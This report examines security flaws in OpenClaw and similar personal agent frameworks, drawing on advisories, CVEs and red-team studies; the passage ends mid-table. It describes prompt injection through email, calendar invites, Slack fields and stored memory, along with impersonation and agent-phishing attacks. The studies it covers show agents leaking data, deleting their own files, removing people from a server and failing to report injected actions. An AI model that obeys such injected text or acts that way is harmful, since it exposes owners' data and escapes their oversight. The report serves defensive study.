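# Security problems in open-source personal agent frameworks that connect to email, calendars and work tools

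## What a personal agent framework is and how it handles a request

A personal agent framework is software that connects a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to one person's accounts, files and tools so that it can carry out tasks for them. The user writes to it in an ordinary messaging app, and it works in their email, calendar, documents and task lists. Often it can control their computer as well. The open-source frameworks run on hardware the user chooses, such as a laptop, a home server or a rented machine, and anyone may inspect and change their code. OpenClaw, released in November 2025, is the best known of these, and researchers have studied its security more than any other framework's.

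The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, but Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue goals on a user's behalf. These tools distinguish it from a chatbot. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) notes that early chatbots could only generate text, whereas an agent can call on anything from simple file operations to code that the model has just written. An agent's error can therefore do damage, such as deleting a file, without a person acting on it first.

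*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that set OpenClaw apart from a conventional chatbot: tools and add-ons, memory that lasts from one session to the next, and access to the operating system. Standing access and scheduled work also matter to someone who connects a mailbox. The user logs in to the mail service once and the framework keeps the permission, so the agent can open the inbox at any hour. The agent can also set up jobs that keep running after the conversation that created them has ended. OpenClaw's developers give the example of an agent that watches an inbox for messages from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. Commercial assistants now have some of these powers too, so the difference is one of degree.

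OpenClaw began as a weekend project by Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, for relaying WhatsApp messages. Its version history, traced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), shows five names: Warelay on 24 November 2025, then Clawdis, Clawdbot, Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later. According to Steinberger's post introducing OpenClaw, Anthropic's lawyers had asked for a name less like Claude. By then the project had over 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and by May Wang and colleagues put the figure above 330,000. In February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that the project would move to a foundation. The OpenClaw Foundation, a US non-profit whose sponsors include OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft, followed in July. Version 2.0, which had 933 contributors, came out at the end of August 2026. Before that, the developers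 had shipped 106 releases in 230 days, so a test of OpenClaw means little without the version and date.

Other frameworks do similar work. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, is OpenClaw's closest rival. NanoClaw is a smaller program that runs its agents inside containers, which isolate them from the rest of the computer. NVIDIA's NemoClaw packages OpenClaw with NVIDIA's models and a more restrictive environment for running commands.

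### The path of a request

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) maps OpenClaw's parts as of April 2026. The order in which a message passes through them has changed little since.

A request enters through a channel, the messaging service people use to talk to the agent. OpenClaw has an adapter for each service, code that receives the message, checks the sender against an allowlist of permitted people, and works out which conversation the message belongs to. The sender check is a trust boundary, a point where requests pass between parties with different rights and should be checked. By default, OpenClaw replies to an unknown sender with a short pairing code and ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. Sender checks have had many flaws, partly because each adapter does its own checking.

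The adapter passes the message to the gateway, the framework's central process. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes a single program that runs all the time and maintains every messaging connection. It queues messages for the same conversation, starts the agent's work and returns the answer. Phones and other computers can connect to it as "nodes" and give it access to their cameras, screen recordings, location or command lines. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on.

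The gateway also holds the access tokens for the user's accounts. An access token lets software use an account without its password, and the token's scopes define what the software may do there, such as read mail but not send it. The mail service checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the request, but it cannot check why the request was made or who originated it. Anyone who controls the gateway can therefore use the connected accounts within those scopes, and Suwansathit and colleagues judge the gateway the highest-risk part of the system for that reason.

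Next the framework assembles the context window, which is all the text the model receives when it decides what to do. It contains the standing instructions, the text of installed skills, the earlier conversation, and any files, web pages or emails the agent has opened during the task. The owner wrote some of this text, OpenClaw's developers wrote some, and a stranger may have written the email, but the model receives it all as one long sequence.

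The model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, though a user can run one at home. With a hosted model, the emails the agent opens leave the user's machine even if everything else stays on it. The model returns either a reply for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to use a specific tool with specific inputs. The framework carries out the call, adds the result to the context window and sends the whole text back to the model, repeating the cycle until the task is finished. The text of an email opened in one round therefore helps determine the agent's action in the next.

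Skills are add-ons that tell the agent how to do a particular kind of task. Wang and colleagues describe a typical skill as having a label that helps the agent find it, instructions in plain language, and supporting material such as scripts and templates. Users can write their own skills or install other people's from ClawHub, the public marketplace. OpenClaw loads skill instructions into the context window at the start of a session and gives them the same authority as the owner's instructions.

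Memory consists of ordinary text files with a searchable index, plus transcripts of past sessions on disk. Material from it returns to the context window in later conversations, so the agent knows, for example, that the user dislikes meetings before ten. A false or malicious sentence, once saved, could reappear weeks later in the same way. As of August 2026, OpenClaw labels every stored passage as coming from the owner, the agent, the system or an untrusted source, and it bars untrusted passages from the process that turns notes into lasting memories.

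The last part of the framework is the tools and the place where they run. The framework handles some calls internally, such as fetching a web page. It sends operating system commands to a local execution process, which checks each command against an allowlist, checks whether it has approval, and then runs it. The command may run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the files, programs and networks it can reach, or directly on the computer with access to everything the user's account can reach. OpenClaw leaves the sandbox off unless the owner turns it on, and its standard setup runs commands without asking anyone for approval, a default that drew criticism again when version 2.0 was released.

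Remote code execution means running programs of one's choice on somebody else's computer over a network. In most software it is about the worst thing a flaw can allow, but in an agent framework it is also a feature, so the security question is who gets to use it. OpenClaw's security guide of May 2026 uses this term for the gateway's ability to run commands on a connected Mac.

### Email, a meeting and a task

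Suppose the user asks the agent by Telegram at half past eight to sort the morning's email, move that afternoon's project review if the client has asked for another time, and update the task tracker to match. The client has written to propose Thursday. The table traces the request through a plausible setup in which the agent has separate tokens for mail, calendar and tracker.

| Step | What the agent reads | Key or token in use | What changes |
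|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the request | The Telegram message and the sender's identity | Telegram bot token | The request joins the session history |
| Prepare the task | Standing instructions, skills, memory, recent conversation | Key for the model provider | Nothing in the user's accounts; the text goes to the model |
| Sort the email | Every new message, including those from strangers | Mail token with scopes to read and relabel | Labels and folders; newsletters go to the archive |
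| Move the meeting | The client's email, the event, free times on Thursday | Calendar token with a scope to edit events | The event's time; the calendar service notifies the guests |
| Update the tracker | The review task and its due date | Tracker token with a scope to edit tasks | The due date, and a comment that colleagues can see |
| Report back | The results of the earlier steps | Telegram bot token | The user gets a summary; the transcript goes to disk |

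A human assistant would take the same steps, but the agent used at least five different keys to fulfil a single request. The user specified the outcome but not the individual actions. The agent rightly based its decision to move the meeting on an email from someone else, because the user had asked it to.

The security problem starts in the third row. To sort the inbox, the agent has to open every message, and anyone who knows the address can send one. A new message might contain a sentence telling the assistant to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. That sentence enters the context window alongside the user's request and is still there two rows later. If the model acts on it, the mail service receives a request with a valid token and carries it out, provided the scopes allow sending.

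Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to break its rules. In prompt injection, the user is the victim and need not have typed anything unusual.

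The tools available to an agent when it reads a message depend partly on how the message arrives. OpenClaw's August 2026 documentation describes an email trigger that hands each incoming message to a separate reader session with few tools, while sending goes through a skill. It contrasts this with Hermes Agent, whose email channel gives an authorised sender the full set of tools in a single session. This account comes from a competitor, though it is detailed and based on Hermes's source code. OpenClaw's reader session covers mail that triggers a job on arrival. If a user asks the main agent to go through the inbox, as in the example, the same messages may well enter a session that has every tool available.

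### Private data, untrusted text and the power to act

Willison (2025) gives the standard account of why this arrangement is dangerous in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He argues that an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker might control, and a way to communicate externally. This is because models are useful for following instructions in text, but cannot reliably identify the source of an instruction once all the text has been combined into one sequence.

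The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. An agent that reads strangers' mail and private files but cannot send anything out can still be misled, but the attacker never receives the data. If an agent can read private files and send messages but only handles text from its owner, the attacker has no way to give it instructions. An agent that browses the web and sends messages but cannot access anything private has no private data to steal.

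The email example has all three elements even when the agent is set up correctly. The inbox alone supplies both private data and untrusted text. The third element, the ability to communicate externally, is hard to remove because Willison includes any web request the agent can make, even loading an image or offering a link for the user to click. The address of the image or link can carry stolen text. A mail token without permission to send would block only one of many ways for data to leave.

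Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, a design rule that builds on Willison's argument, widens his third element to cover changing things as well as communicating. The rule allows an agent no more than two of the three powers within one session until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions. This version fits the personal agent better because a forged request that moves the project review or closes the wrong task does damage even if no data leaves the account.

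The argument shows that an attack is possible but does not estimate how often one would succeed. Whether a model follows an injected instruction depends on the model and the wording, and OpenClaw's own guide warns that older and smaller models resist much less well than the newest ones. Willison argues that partial resistance is not enough, because an attacker can keep rewording the message. Vendors of filtering products often advertise that they catch 95 per cent of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. He also notes that when researchers reported such attacks on commercial products, the vendors usually fixed them by closing the route by which data got out. Personal agent frameworks are designed to let users combine tools themselves, and nobody is in a position to close that route for a combination a user has put together at home.

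### One trusted person

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* sets one trust boundary per gateway, meaning one owner or, in the more recent wording, a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent shares its powers, so if a whole company can write to one agent on Slack, any employee can have it use any account connected to it. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can also read the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway, including other people's transcripts. The developers recommend separate gateways, ideally on separate machines, for people who do not trust each other. Hermes Agent's developers similarly treat all authorised callers as equally trusted.

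Within that model, the owner first decides who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and only then considers the language model, on the assumption that someone will manage to manipulate it. This order is sensible, but the first step does little for email, because people can send messages to the inbox without asking to talk to the agent or going through a pairing check. According to the May 2026 guide, the content the agent reads can carry hostile instructions even if only the owner can message it.

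By default, the model's commands run with the owner's full authority, but the developers do not regard the model as trustworthy and limit its ability to change the rules it acts under. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) is a security advisory, a notice that describes a vulnerability, its severity and the version that fixes it. The flaw concerned changes that the agent could make to the gateway's own settings. OpenClaw had relied on a list of forbidden changes, which version 2026.4.23 replaced with a short list of permitted ones. The maintainers kept the severity at "high" although only the owner could reach the function, reasoning that the model "is not a trusted principal", that is, not a party with rights of its own.

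On this view, a successful prompt injection is not a vulnerability by itself. The maintainers close such reports without action unless the attack also gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. This is understandable, since the agent did only what its owner had allowed it to do. But the rule may partly explain why only 11 of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues collected between January and April 2026 concerned the context window. If an email tricked the agent into forwarding an invoice, and the agent's mail token permitted forwarding, the attack would probably not be counted.

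## How the framework decides who may give it orders

More than half of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues collected concern the two parts of OpenClaw that decide whose orders to accept. The channel adapters check the people who send messages, and the gateway checks the programs that connect to it. A flaw in either can let a stranger use the agent without tricking the model.

Researchers filed the advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit produced 73 of them by mid-February. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while the maintainers were still merging repairs for the first batch, and 247 more came by mid-April. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the advisories by attack surface (where an attacker can interact with the system) and by the stage of an attack each flaw serves. For selected advisories, they compared the code before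 and after the repair to find the cause.

| Attack surface | What it covers | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connections from other programs, their tokens and permissions | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channels | Sender checks and incoming messages on 15 messaging services | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | The allowlist and approvals for operating system commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | The handover from the model's tool call to the tool | 69 | 14.7% |
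| Container boundary | The sandbox around commands | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Installing and loading add-ons | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | The text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | The user's files, command line and network | 3 | 0.6% |
| Model provider | The connection to the company that runs the model | 2 | 0.4% |
| Communication between agents | Messages from one agent to another | 1 | 0.2% |

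The gateway also has the most serious findings, with 7 critical and 47 high-severity advisories. These counts reflect where researchers looked and what they found, not how often attackers succeed. The channel figure is high partly because fifteen adapters could each repeat the same mistake and receive a separate advisory. The paper does not explain how its authors classified advisories that touched several surfaces, so the gap of two between gateway and channels is not meaningful.

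The ranking has also changed since an earlier snapshot of 190 advisories, taken in February, when command policy came first with 46, ahead of the gateway with 40 and the channels with 35. The paper's closer analysis of causes uses that smaller set, dividing the 35 channel advisories into 13 on sender identity, 10 on webhooks and 12 on leaked credentials or injected content. It gives no such breakdown for the 119.

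### Names that anyone can change

Messaging services usually supply both a permanent identifier and a name that the sender chooses, and an adapter can look up either one on the allowlist. Only the identifier can show that the sender is the same person the owner approved. OpenClaw accepted the name in the 13 identity advisories, which cover Telegram, Nextcloud Talk, Google Chat, Discord, iMessage and several other services.

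Nextcloud Talk is a chat service that organisations can host themselves. If an owner put "alice" on the allowlist to approve the account with that permanent identifier, OpenClaw compared the entry with the sender's identifier and, if that did not match, with the sender's display name. Any other user of the same Nextcloud server could change their display name to "alice" without any special rights, and the adapter would pass their messages to the agent as if the owner had approved them.

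Telegram gives each account a permanent number and also lets people register a username. Usernames are unique, so an attacker cannot copy one that is in use, but can claim one that its holder has given up. An owner who had approved "@alice" would then have unknowingly approved the username's new holder.

The developers had added name matching deliberately, as a convenience. OpenClaw's automated tests included a case confirming that a Telegram username on the allowlist gave its holder access. Since the repair, the same test has checked that access by username is refused.

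The repairs were short. For Nextcloud Talk, the developers removed the display name from the check. On Telegram, many owners had filled their allowlists with usernames, so accepting only numeric IDs would have locked out people they trusted. To avoid this, OpenClaw's repair tool looks up the numeric ID for each username and writes it into the allowlist. If a username already belongs to someone new, the tool will presumably record that person's ID, so owners have reason to check the updated list.

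Suwansathit and colleagues blame the repetition on the way OpenClaw grew. Different people wrote the adapters, each following the conventions of one messaging service, and the project had no shared code for identifying senders. They argue that a single identity check, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13 advisories. An error in shared code would also affect every channel, but the maintainers would have to find and fix it only once.

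### Unsigned messages

A permanent identifier is useful only if the message really came from the messaging service. Many services deliver messages through a webhook, a web address where the adapter receives automatic notices. Anyone who discovers the address can send it a notice naming any sender they like. To prevent this, the service and the adapter share a secret. The service uses it to compute a signature from each notice, and the adapter repeats the calculation and rejects the notice if the results differ.

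Ten advisories from the February snapshot describe adapters that accepted notices without this check. The adapter for Telnyx, a telephone and text-message service, had no check, and Telegram's skipped it under the wrong conditions. The adapter for Twilio, another telephone service, made an exception for requests that seemed to come from the same computer. This exception is useful for testing, but many owners put a relay program in front of OpenClaw, which can make traffic from the whole internet look local.

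OpenClaw's documentation described the Twilio exception as "less secure", which understated the risk, since a forged notice could carry the identifier of an approved sender. The repairs removed all exceptions to the signature check.

Messages between agents had a related problem. OpenClaw lets one agent send a prompt to another, and it stored that prompt in the second agent's history as though a user had typed it. Someone who had manipulated the first agent could therefore give the second agent orders that appeared to come from a user. OpenClaw now records whether each such message came from an outside user, another session or the system itself, and adds a short note to the text of messages from another session. The note helps only if the model takes account of it.

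### Programs that connect to the gateway

OpenClaw's browser control page, its command-line tool, and the phones and computers that serve as nodes all connect to the gateway through a WebSocket, which stays open so that both ends can send messages at any time. The gateway admits any program that presents a valid gateway token and assigns it the role of node or operator. An operator can give orders within the scopes on its token.

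The gateway token is separate from the access tokens for email and calendars, but an operator can use those through the agent.

CVE-2026-25253, which OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.1.29 on 30 January 2026, exposed this token. The control page took the gateway's address from the link that opened it, saved it and connected immediately, sending the stored token. An attacker could therefore obtain the token if a user opened a link containing the attacker's address.

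Mav Levin, a researcher at the security company depthfirst, points out in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) that the stolen token alone was of limited use. Most people run the gateway on their own computer, where outsiders cannot reach it even with a valid token. Levin got around this with another flaw. Browsers restrict how a page on one website can interact with another site, but they rely on the receiving program to check which website a WebSocket connection comes from. OpenClaw's gateway did not check, so a malicious page in the owner's browser could connect to the gateway on the owner's machine and log in with the stolen token.

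That token let its holder administer the gateway and change exec approvals. An attacker could turn off the approval step, make commands run outside the container and then run any program on the computer. The attack took milliseconds and only required the owner to visit the page.

The Hacker News (2026) asked Levin whether it was a design weakness that OpenClaw's safety features could be managed through the gateway. Levin replied that the sandbox and other safeguards were meant to contain a model misled by prompt injection, and that users might wrongly expect them to limit this attack too. The safeguards could not limit it because the attacker could change them just as the owner could.

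The fix makes the control page ask for confirmation before it connects to a new gateway address. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) lists every earlier version as vulnerable, including gateways that accept only local connections, and rates the severity 8.8 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the official record of the flaw, includes a 3 February assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It rates the possible impact as "total" and lists exploitation as proof of concept, meaning that a working demonstration existed but CISA had not recorded attacks on real users.

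Suwansathit and colleagues describe how the agent's own tools also trusted an address they should not have. OpenClaw let a tool call specify any gateway to contact. If an attacker got the model to specify a hostile server, for example through a prompt injection, OpenClaw would send its token there without anyone clicking a link. The attacker could then log in as an operator and use a function meant for passing commands to connected machines to rewrite the list of approved commands, after which the next command would run with the user's full rights.

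OpenClaw's maintainers had rated each flaw moderate or high, but together the flaws let an attacker go from one tool call to control of the computer, because each part of the code checked only its own step. OpenClaw now accepts only the owner's configured gateway and local addresses in such a call, and it has closed the route to the approvals list. The paper reconstructs the attack from the code changes and reports no trial on a running system. If outsiders could not reach the gateway, the attacker would still have needed a way in, as Levin did. The tool flaw shares an advisory number with CVE-2026-25253, so a tally of takeover flaws could easily count it twice.

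### Claw Chain

*Claw Chain*, published by the data security company Cyera on 15 May 2026, describes four flaws that an attacker could exploit after getting code to run inside OpenShell, one of the sandboxes OpenClaw can use. The attacker might do this through a malicious plugin or a prompt injection.

One of the four vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-44118, let a program falsely claim to be the owner. OpenClaw has a local connection for tools that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software. Requests on this connection carried a label indicating whether the sender was the owner, and OpenClaw accepted the label without checking it against the login. Any program on the machine with a valid token for the connection could label itself the owner and take control of the gateway's settings and scheduled jobs. The Nextcloud Talk error was similar, but involved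 a person instead of a program. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, the fix issues separate tokens to owners and non-owners, and OpenClaw now uses only the token to determine whether the sender is the owner.

Two of the other flaws depended on timing. OpenClaw checked that a file was inside the sandbox before opening it, but an attacker could redirect the path between the two steps. One of these flaws allowed reading outside the sandbox, and the other, which Cyera rates the most severe of the four at 9.6, allowed writing there. The remaining flaw, in the command filter, exposed stored keys. An attacker could combine the flaws to collect passwords, gain the owner's privileges and make changes that would last beyond the session.

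OpenClaw fixed all four flaws in version 2026.4.22, according to The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors*. Cyera, which sells tools to find and protect data that AI agents can reach, advised companies to install the update within 24 hours and replace every key that OpenClaw could have read. That is sound advice for anyone who relied on OpenShell, but the sandbox escapes matter less to owners who never turned on a sandbox, because commands on their machines can already read and change the same files.

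### How many gateways are open to the internet

An attacker can use a stolen token most easily against a gateway that accepts connections from anywhere. Some owners change the default to allow this, for example to reach a rented server from home. Published counts of OpenClaw installations found online range from about 21,000 to about 180,000.

The low figure dates from the final week of January 2026, when the project was changing its name and attracting worldwide attention. CyberInsider reported that the number of instances rose from 1,000 to more than 21,000 that week. For May, Cyera gives about 65,000 from Shodan and about 180,000 from ZoomEye, two search engines that contact addresses across the internet and index the replies, so that users can look for replies typical of a particular program. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* combined these separate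 counts into a range, "65,000 to 180,000", which reads like the uncertainty in a single measurement.

Cyera does not explain the difference. Scanners vary in which addresses and ports they try, how they recognise a program, and how long they keep an entry after a machine goes offline. One installation may also answer at several addresses. The rise from 21,000 in January to 180,000 in May may therefore reflect a change of scanner as much as new installations. Measuring a trend would require repeated counts by the same scanner using the same method.

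An "exposed" installation is one that responds to requests from the public internet in a way that looks like OpenClaw. Exposure is a weakness because an attacker can try stolen tokens and newly published flaws against the installation directly. But the response alone does not show whether the gateway requires a token, which version it runs, whether anyone has connected a mailbox to it or whether it has been broken into. Gateways missing from the count are not necessarily safe either, since CVE-2026-25253 worked on gateways that scanners could not detect.

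### When the model has to decide

If a message gets past the adapter and the gateway, only the model can still distinguish the owner from a stranger. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to mislead six OpenClaw agents. Four ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a Discord chat server shared with its owner and other people. The team upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February, so the results span more than one version.

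The agents often did what strangers asked. One researcher, who was not the owner, told an agent called Ash that time was short and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, nearly all unrelated to the researcher, and supplied the text of nine messages on request. Another agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox in which the team had planted a made-up owner's social security number, bank details and medical information. Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number but sent the emails unredacted when the researcher asked for them.

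An identity test exposed a flaw much like the one in the allowlist. A researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner, Chris. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the researcher's permanent Discord identifier had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. Ash, which had no record of the earlier conversation there, accepted the name, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and handed over administrator access. The identifier was still available, but no rule required the model to check it. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's identifier into the agent's standing instructions, which they describe as a partial remedy for one platform.

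In a later trial that used the same false identity, Ash emailed an invented accusation against a named person to its entire contact list. Another researcher persuaded Ash to save a link to a shared rulebook in its memory, then edited the rulebook. Ash followed the new rules, removed people from the Discord server and tried to get other agents to shut down.

Other attempts failed. Ash rejected more than fourteen variations on instructions that were disguised or made to look official, including some hidden in an image. An agent refused to forge the sender of an email, and Jarvis would not alter stored messages even after disclosing them. The two Claude agents dismissed an email whose sender claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right, but they confirmed this by asking the Discord account that the email had called compromised. Shapira's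 website for the project lists ten vulnerabilities and six examples of safe behaviour.

These findings can't be used to calculate a failure rate because the researchers were looking for examples and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several of them failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. Some details are also unsettled. For example, two agents were caught in a pointless exchange of messages for at least nine days according to the paper, but for about an hour according to the website.

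Peter Steinberger objected to the study in a post on OpenClaw's website. He wrote that the researchers had run the agents "in sudo mode", with administrator rights over their machines, disabled guardrails and no sandboxing, and had presented the results as what an ordinary user gets. He said they had also broken OpenClaw's rule of one trusted person per agent by sharing each agent with people its owner had no reason to trust. These strangers, he argued, therefore had only the access the owners had given them.

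Shapira and colleagues have since conceded much of this. In their revised text, they state that unrestricted command access departed from the default settings, and that the setup did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against giving untrusted people direct access to a channel such as Discord. They now call the setup a "homebrewed" system for several users and agents. The complaint about sandboxing is weaker because the virtual machines kept the agents away from anyone's personal computer, and a standard OpenClaw installation also leaves its own sandbox off.

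Steinberger is right that the study does not show what happens to a typical owner who does not share the agent. With the default pairing step in place, a stranger's private message would probably never have reached Ash, whatever display name the stranger used. The deleted files and the expulsions from Discord are stronger evidence of the danger of sharing a powerful agent than of a defect in OpenClaw's login, so they are still relevant to any company that shares one agent.

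The objection does not account for the disclosures from the mailbox. Any email assistant needs to read and reply to messages, with or without administrator rights. Some of the study's requests also arrived by email, which the pairing step does not screen. In one case a researcher emailed Ash a secret and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting mail, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own mail setup. The owner had to reinstall the setup, and the message was still on the mail provider's server. Newer models may handle such requests better than those of February 2026 did, but restricting the agent to one trusted person would not have stopped that email from arriving.

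## Instructions hidden in email, invitations and documents

An outsider who knows only the owner's email address can redirect an agent by prompt injection, without defeating any of the checks on senders and programs.

In the earlier example of the morning's email, the project review and the task tracker, a stranger might also have written overnight, posing as the client's accounts department. The stranger asks whoever looks after the inbox to send last month's invoices to a new address.

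The Telegram adapter checks the owner's permanent identifier and accepts the request, and the gateway starts a session. The agent calls its mail tool, and the mail service checks the access token and returns the new messages, including the stranger's. The framework adds them to the context window and sends the whole text to the model. If the model treats the stranger's request as part of the job, it returns two tool calls, one to search for the invoices and one to send them. The mail service receives a genuine token whose scopes cover searching and sending, so it does both. The agent then moves the review, updates the tracker and reports to the owner, perhaps without mentioning the invoices.

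Every login check worked. The owner had sent the Telegram message, and the agent had permission to use the mailbox. But no check determined whether the request for the invoices came from the owner or the stranger.

Outsiders can also insert instructions at later steps in the task. The agent reads the calendar to find a free hour on Thursday, and some calendar services show an invitation there before the user has accepted it, with a title and description written by the sender. Text in attached documents, shared files and task tracker comments reaches the model in the same way.

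A command policy does not help much here, because the owner has to permit the mail program for the agent to answer the client. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the attacker has already manipulated the model by the time the policy applies. The policy receives an ordinary tool call, with no information about why the model made it. They call this stage of an attack "context manipulation" and found no equivalent in MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of intruders' techniques, because the attacker runs no code and breaks no rule.

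### Tests with hostile emails

Snyk's *Your Clawdbot (OpenClaw) AI Assistant Has Shell Access* (2026) describes an early demonstration from January. Luca Beurer-Kellner, a researcher at the security company, emailed his own agent from an unfamiliar address, identified himself as its owner, and asked for details of its main configuration file. The agent sent them. The file holds the gateway token and keys for the model provider and other services.

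Snyk gives two large caveats about the demonstration. The agent first asked Beurer-Kellner whether it should answer, and he agreed. Snyk had also tuned the agent to be unusually eager. According to the article, the agent asked for confirmation by default, but many users had publicly described agents that fetched and answered email on their own. The demonstration is therefore good evidence about those agents, but weaker evidence about agents with cautious owners.

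Snyk also warns against relying on a sandbox to stop such attacks, because an agent with permission to delete or forward mail can do so from inside one.

By spring these attacks had become harder to repeat. In *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering*, Patrick Walsh of the security company IronCore Labs describes trying in early April 2026 to make an OpenClaw agent forward private mail. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and wrote hourly summaries of a mailbox. Walsh tried the patterns that others had reported as successful and many more, but every direct attempt failed. The agent flagged several messages to its owner as likely injection attempts and left the decision to the owner when it was unsure. Walsh credits better model training, OpenClaw's fixes since January and the way it marks untrusted text. He adds that the published demonstrations he examined either did not name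 the model or used an older or open-source one.

An agent that rejects disguised commands may still comply with a plain request. *Phishing for Lobsters* (9 June 2026), by the security company Varonis, reports four simulated phishing attacks on an OpenClaw agent, tested with GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one, the testers used an outside Gmail account to pose as "Dan", the team lead, and asked for access to a test system during a supposed emergency. The agent searched the mailbox and sent back cloud keys, database passwords and login details. In another, they posed as a colleague working from home and asked for that week's customer export. The agent sent a list of 247 business customers with contact details and contract data.

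Varonis ran each test with and without an instruction to beware of phishing and verify senders, and both of these attacks succeeded either way. The agent did better against technical tricks. It inspected a malicious request for access to a Google account and stopped before granting it. It also blocked a fake gift card offer when it had the safety instruction, but without the instruction it opened the page and filled in the form with invented credentials before it recognised the fraud.

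Varonis calls the successful attacks "agent phishing" and distinguishes them from prompt injection, though it admits the line is blurred. The distinction is useful because nothing in Dan's email looks like an attack on a language model. A filter that searches for disguised commands would probably let it through, and only verifying Dan's identity would help.

The agents' different jobs may partly explain why Varonis's results differ from Walsh's. Walsh's agent had to summarise mail, while Varonis's treated each incoming email as a task to classify, plan and delegate. Varonis reports a verdict for each scenario rather than a rate over many trials, so its results cannot show how often Dan would succeed.

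*AutoRedClaw* (2026), an October study of automated attacks on agents, reports success rates for ordinary prompt injection, though only against coding agents. With instructions hidden in emails, files or web pages, the attack succeeded in seven of 30 cases (23.3 per cent) against OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and five of 30 (16.7 per cent) against Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. The difference between the products could easily be due to chance, but the rate for GPT-5.4 is far higher than Walsh's experience with that model would suggest. A success rate for one combination of model, task and attack is a poor guide to the rate for another.

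### Channel descriptions, log headers and file paths

Suwansathit and colleagues discuss four advisories about text that reached OpenClaw's model from places where the developers had not expected instructions. OpenClaw put Slack channel descriptions into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model is trained to rank above other text. It copied headers from the logs of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, directly into the context window. It displayed the names of linked resources as though they were the agent's memories. It also included parts of file paths, so text in a folder's name could reach the model.

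A language model can act on any sentence it receives, including one in a channel description or a folder name. The developers treated these fields as display information only, as ordinary software does.

The Slack flaw shows how hard such problems are to rate. Tenable's *CVE-2026-24764* gives its severity as low and lists it as affecting versions up to 2026.2.2, with a fix in 2026.2.3. But the title of the original notice, as reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-782P-5FR5-7FJ8* (2026), refers to remote code execution. Both descriptions are defensible, because an attacker could trigger tool calls, but only if they could edit a channel's description, the owner had connected Slack and enabled tools, and the model followed instructions placed there.

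A later Slack flaw let messages from unapproved people bypass the sender check. According to GitLab's *GHSA-7hrg-5w46-5r2x* (2026), the adapter checked only the person who replied in a thread before version 2026.4.2, so a reply from someone on the allowlist could bring the rest of the thread into the context window, including messages from people not on the list.

Developers can fix flaws like these by removing the text or moving it to a less trusted place, but they cannot do this with the body of an email because the agent has to read it to do its job.

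### False memories

An injected instruction that the agent saves to memory can reappear in later sessions, even after the owner has deleted the email. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, describes how the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated this on 3 February. Instructions on a web page led the model to run a script without telling the user, and the script added further instructions to the system prompts of future sessions.

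In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of false text after it has been stored. They connected a live OpenClaw installation on a Mac Mini to Gmail, local files and the payment service Stripe in test mode. They chose 12 harmful outcomes. Six were leaks of items such as a passport scan, medical notes or customer records. The other six were actions that are hard to reverse, such as issuing refunds, permanently deleting email or sending a message that ends a contract.

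The researchers divided OpenClaw's stored state into three kinds. Knowledge is the facts, habits and preferences the agent has learnt about its owner. Identity is the files that describe the agent, its owner and its rules of conduct. Capability is the installed skills. In most tests the researchers planted false content in one session and made an ordinary-sounding request in another. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over five runs.

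| Model | Nothing planted | Knowledge | Identity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0 | 44.2 | 33.1 | 55.4 |
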